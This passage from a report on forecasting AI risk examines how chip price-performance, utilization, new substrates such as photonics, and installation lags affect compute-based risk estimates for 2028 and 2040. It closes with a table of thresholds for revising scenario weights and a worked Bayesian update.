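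Spending and price also affect each other. Cheaper chips can attract more buyers, but buyers who all expand at once push prices up. *GATE* includes this effect by making rapid expansion increasingly expensive. With its central cost exponent of 4, and a scaling constant of 1 chosen here for illustration, adding 10% to the world's stock of compute costs 16% more than the list price, and doubling the stock costs 3.75 times the list price. The *Takeoff speeds report* similarly says that if AI were adding trillions of dollars to the economy, competition for chips could push prices back up.

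Some forecasts assume that users get a chip's peak speed, which *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes as a theoretical ceiling. If utilization stays the same, this error overstates the amount of compute but not its growth, so the 54-fold gain in the example would still be right. The error matters much more for a new substrate. By Amdahl's law, an optical chip that did 60% of the work ten times faster would make the whole job only 2.2 times faster. The third scenario's gain would then fall from 540-fold to about 120-fold, and the combined risk would fall from 7.2% to 5.6%.

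Finally, a forecast can go wrong by ignoring the order of events. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 1,000 times as much training compute as today's largest run. At 5× growth a year, developers would reach that level in early 2031. A photonic chip that went on sale in 2034 could make the system cheaper to run and more widely available, but it couldn't change when the system first appeared. A simulation should therefore proceed year by year and count each chip's benefits only after companies have installed it.

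Installation takes time too. If companies spend the same amount each year and chips last four years, a chip that is twice as good raises total computing power by only a quarter in its first year.

### Estimates for 2028 and 2040

For 2028, the choice of hardware scenario hardly matters. Two years of growth gives a 1.4-fold gain in the slowdown and a 2.2-fold gain on trend. In the example, the yearly risk would be 1.2% in the slowdown and 1.5% on trend. The estimate can also leave out a new substrate. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about 2.1 years to build, so most of the data centres that will run AI in 2028 are already operating or under construction.

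A forecaster estimating risk for 2028 should pay more attention to spending, algorithms and who will have access to the models. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current trends in compute, investment and energy could continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not.

By 2040, the slowdown gives a 13-fold gain and a yearly risk of 3.4%, the trend about 270-fold and 14%, and the new substrate about 2,700-fold and 43%. The original weights would give a combined risk of about 15%, but they no longer seem right. Keeping up the trend that long would probably require more than the remaining improvement in silicon's energy efficiency, and a new substrate would have had more time to mature. Weights of 45% for the slowdown, 30% for the trend and 25% for a new substrate give about 17%. The combined figure barely changes because the added weight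 on the slowdown nearly offsets the added weight on a new substrate, so that figure alone doesn't show how much more uncertain the later estimate is.

An estimate for 2040 should also include a scenario in which AI speeds up chip research. The rule linking compute to harm becomes less reliable over such a long period, since attackers and defenders may use systems very different from today's.

### When to change the weights

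Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to explain away unwelcome evidence. The thresholds below are judgements, not published standards.

| Observation | Recent value | Threshold | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips sold | 1.49× a year | Below 1.3× a year on average for three years | More weight on the slowdown |
| Same | 1.49× a year | Above 1.8× a year on average for three years | Add a scenario faster than the trend |
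| 16-bit operations per joule in the best GPU | Rubin, about 1.2 times the H100 | Less than 1.5 times Rubin by 2030 | More weight on the slowdown |
| Computing power sold each quarter | Growing 2.5× a year | Growth below 1.5× a year for four quarters | More weight on the slowdown, if production drives progress |
| Non-silicon chips | Negligible sales | 1% of AI chip spending by 2031, with independent tests on large commercial models | Raise the weight on a new substrate, or cut it to 5% if they miss the threshold |
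| Time from starting a leading chip's design to volume production | About three years | Under two years for two different chips | Add a scenario for AI-assisted chip research |
| Agents the world's chips can run | Grew 1.8 times as much as peak speed in a year | Twice as much in another year | Measure hardware by agents, not FLOP/s |

The weights should change according to Bayes' rule, which makes a scenario's new weight proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability of the observation if that scenario is true. Suppose price-performance grows by an average of 1.25× a year from 2027 to 2029. With yearly shocks as large as those for transistors (a K of 0.24), this growth is about 2.1 times as likely in the slowdown as on trend. In the third scenario, expected growth is the same as on trend until the new substrate arrives. The slowdown's weight would therefore rise from 35% to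 about 54%, while the trend's would fall from 50% to about 36% and the third scenario's from 15% to about 11%. The combined risk for 2036 would fall from 7.2% to 5.8%.

One slow year should change the estimate much less. The same growth over a single year would be only about 1.3 times as likely with the slowdown as without it, and a pause between chip generations could easily cause a slow year. Even if growth were exactly 1.2× a year, it would take nearly six years of price data to favour the slowdown by ten to one. Measurements of energy efficiency and independent tests of new kinds of chips can provide evidence sooner, because engineers can do both before the chips sell in large numbers.
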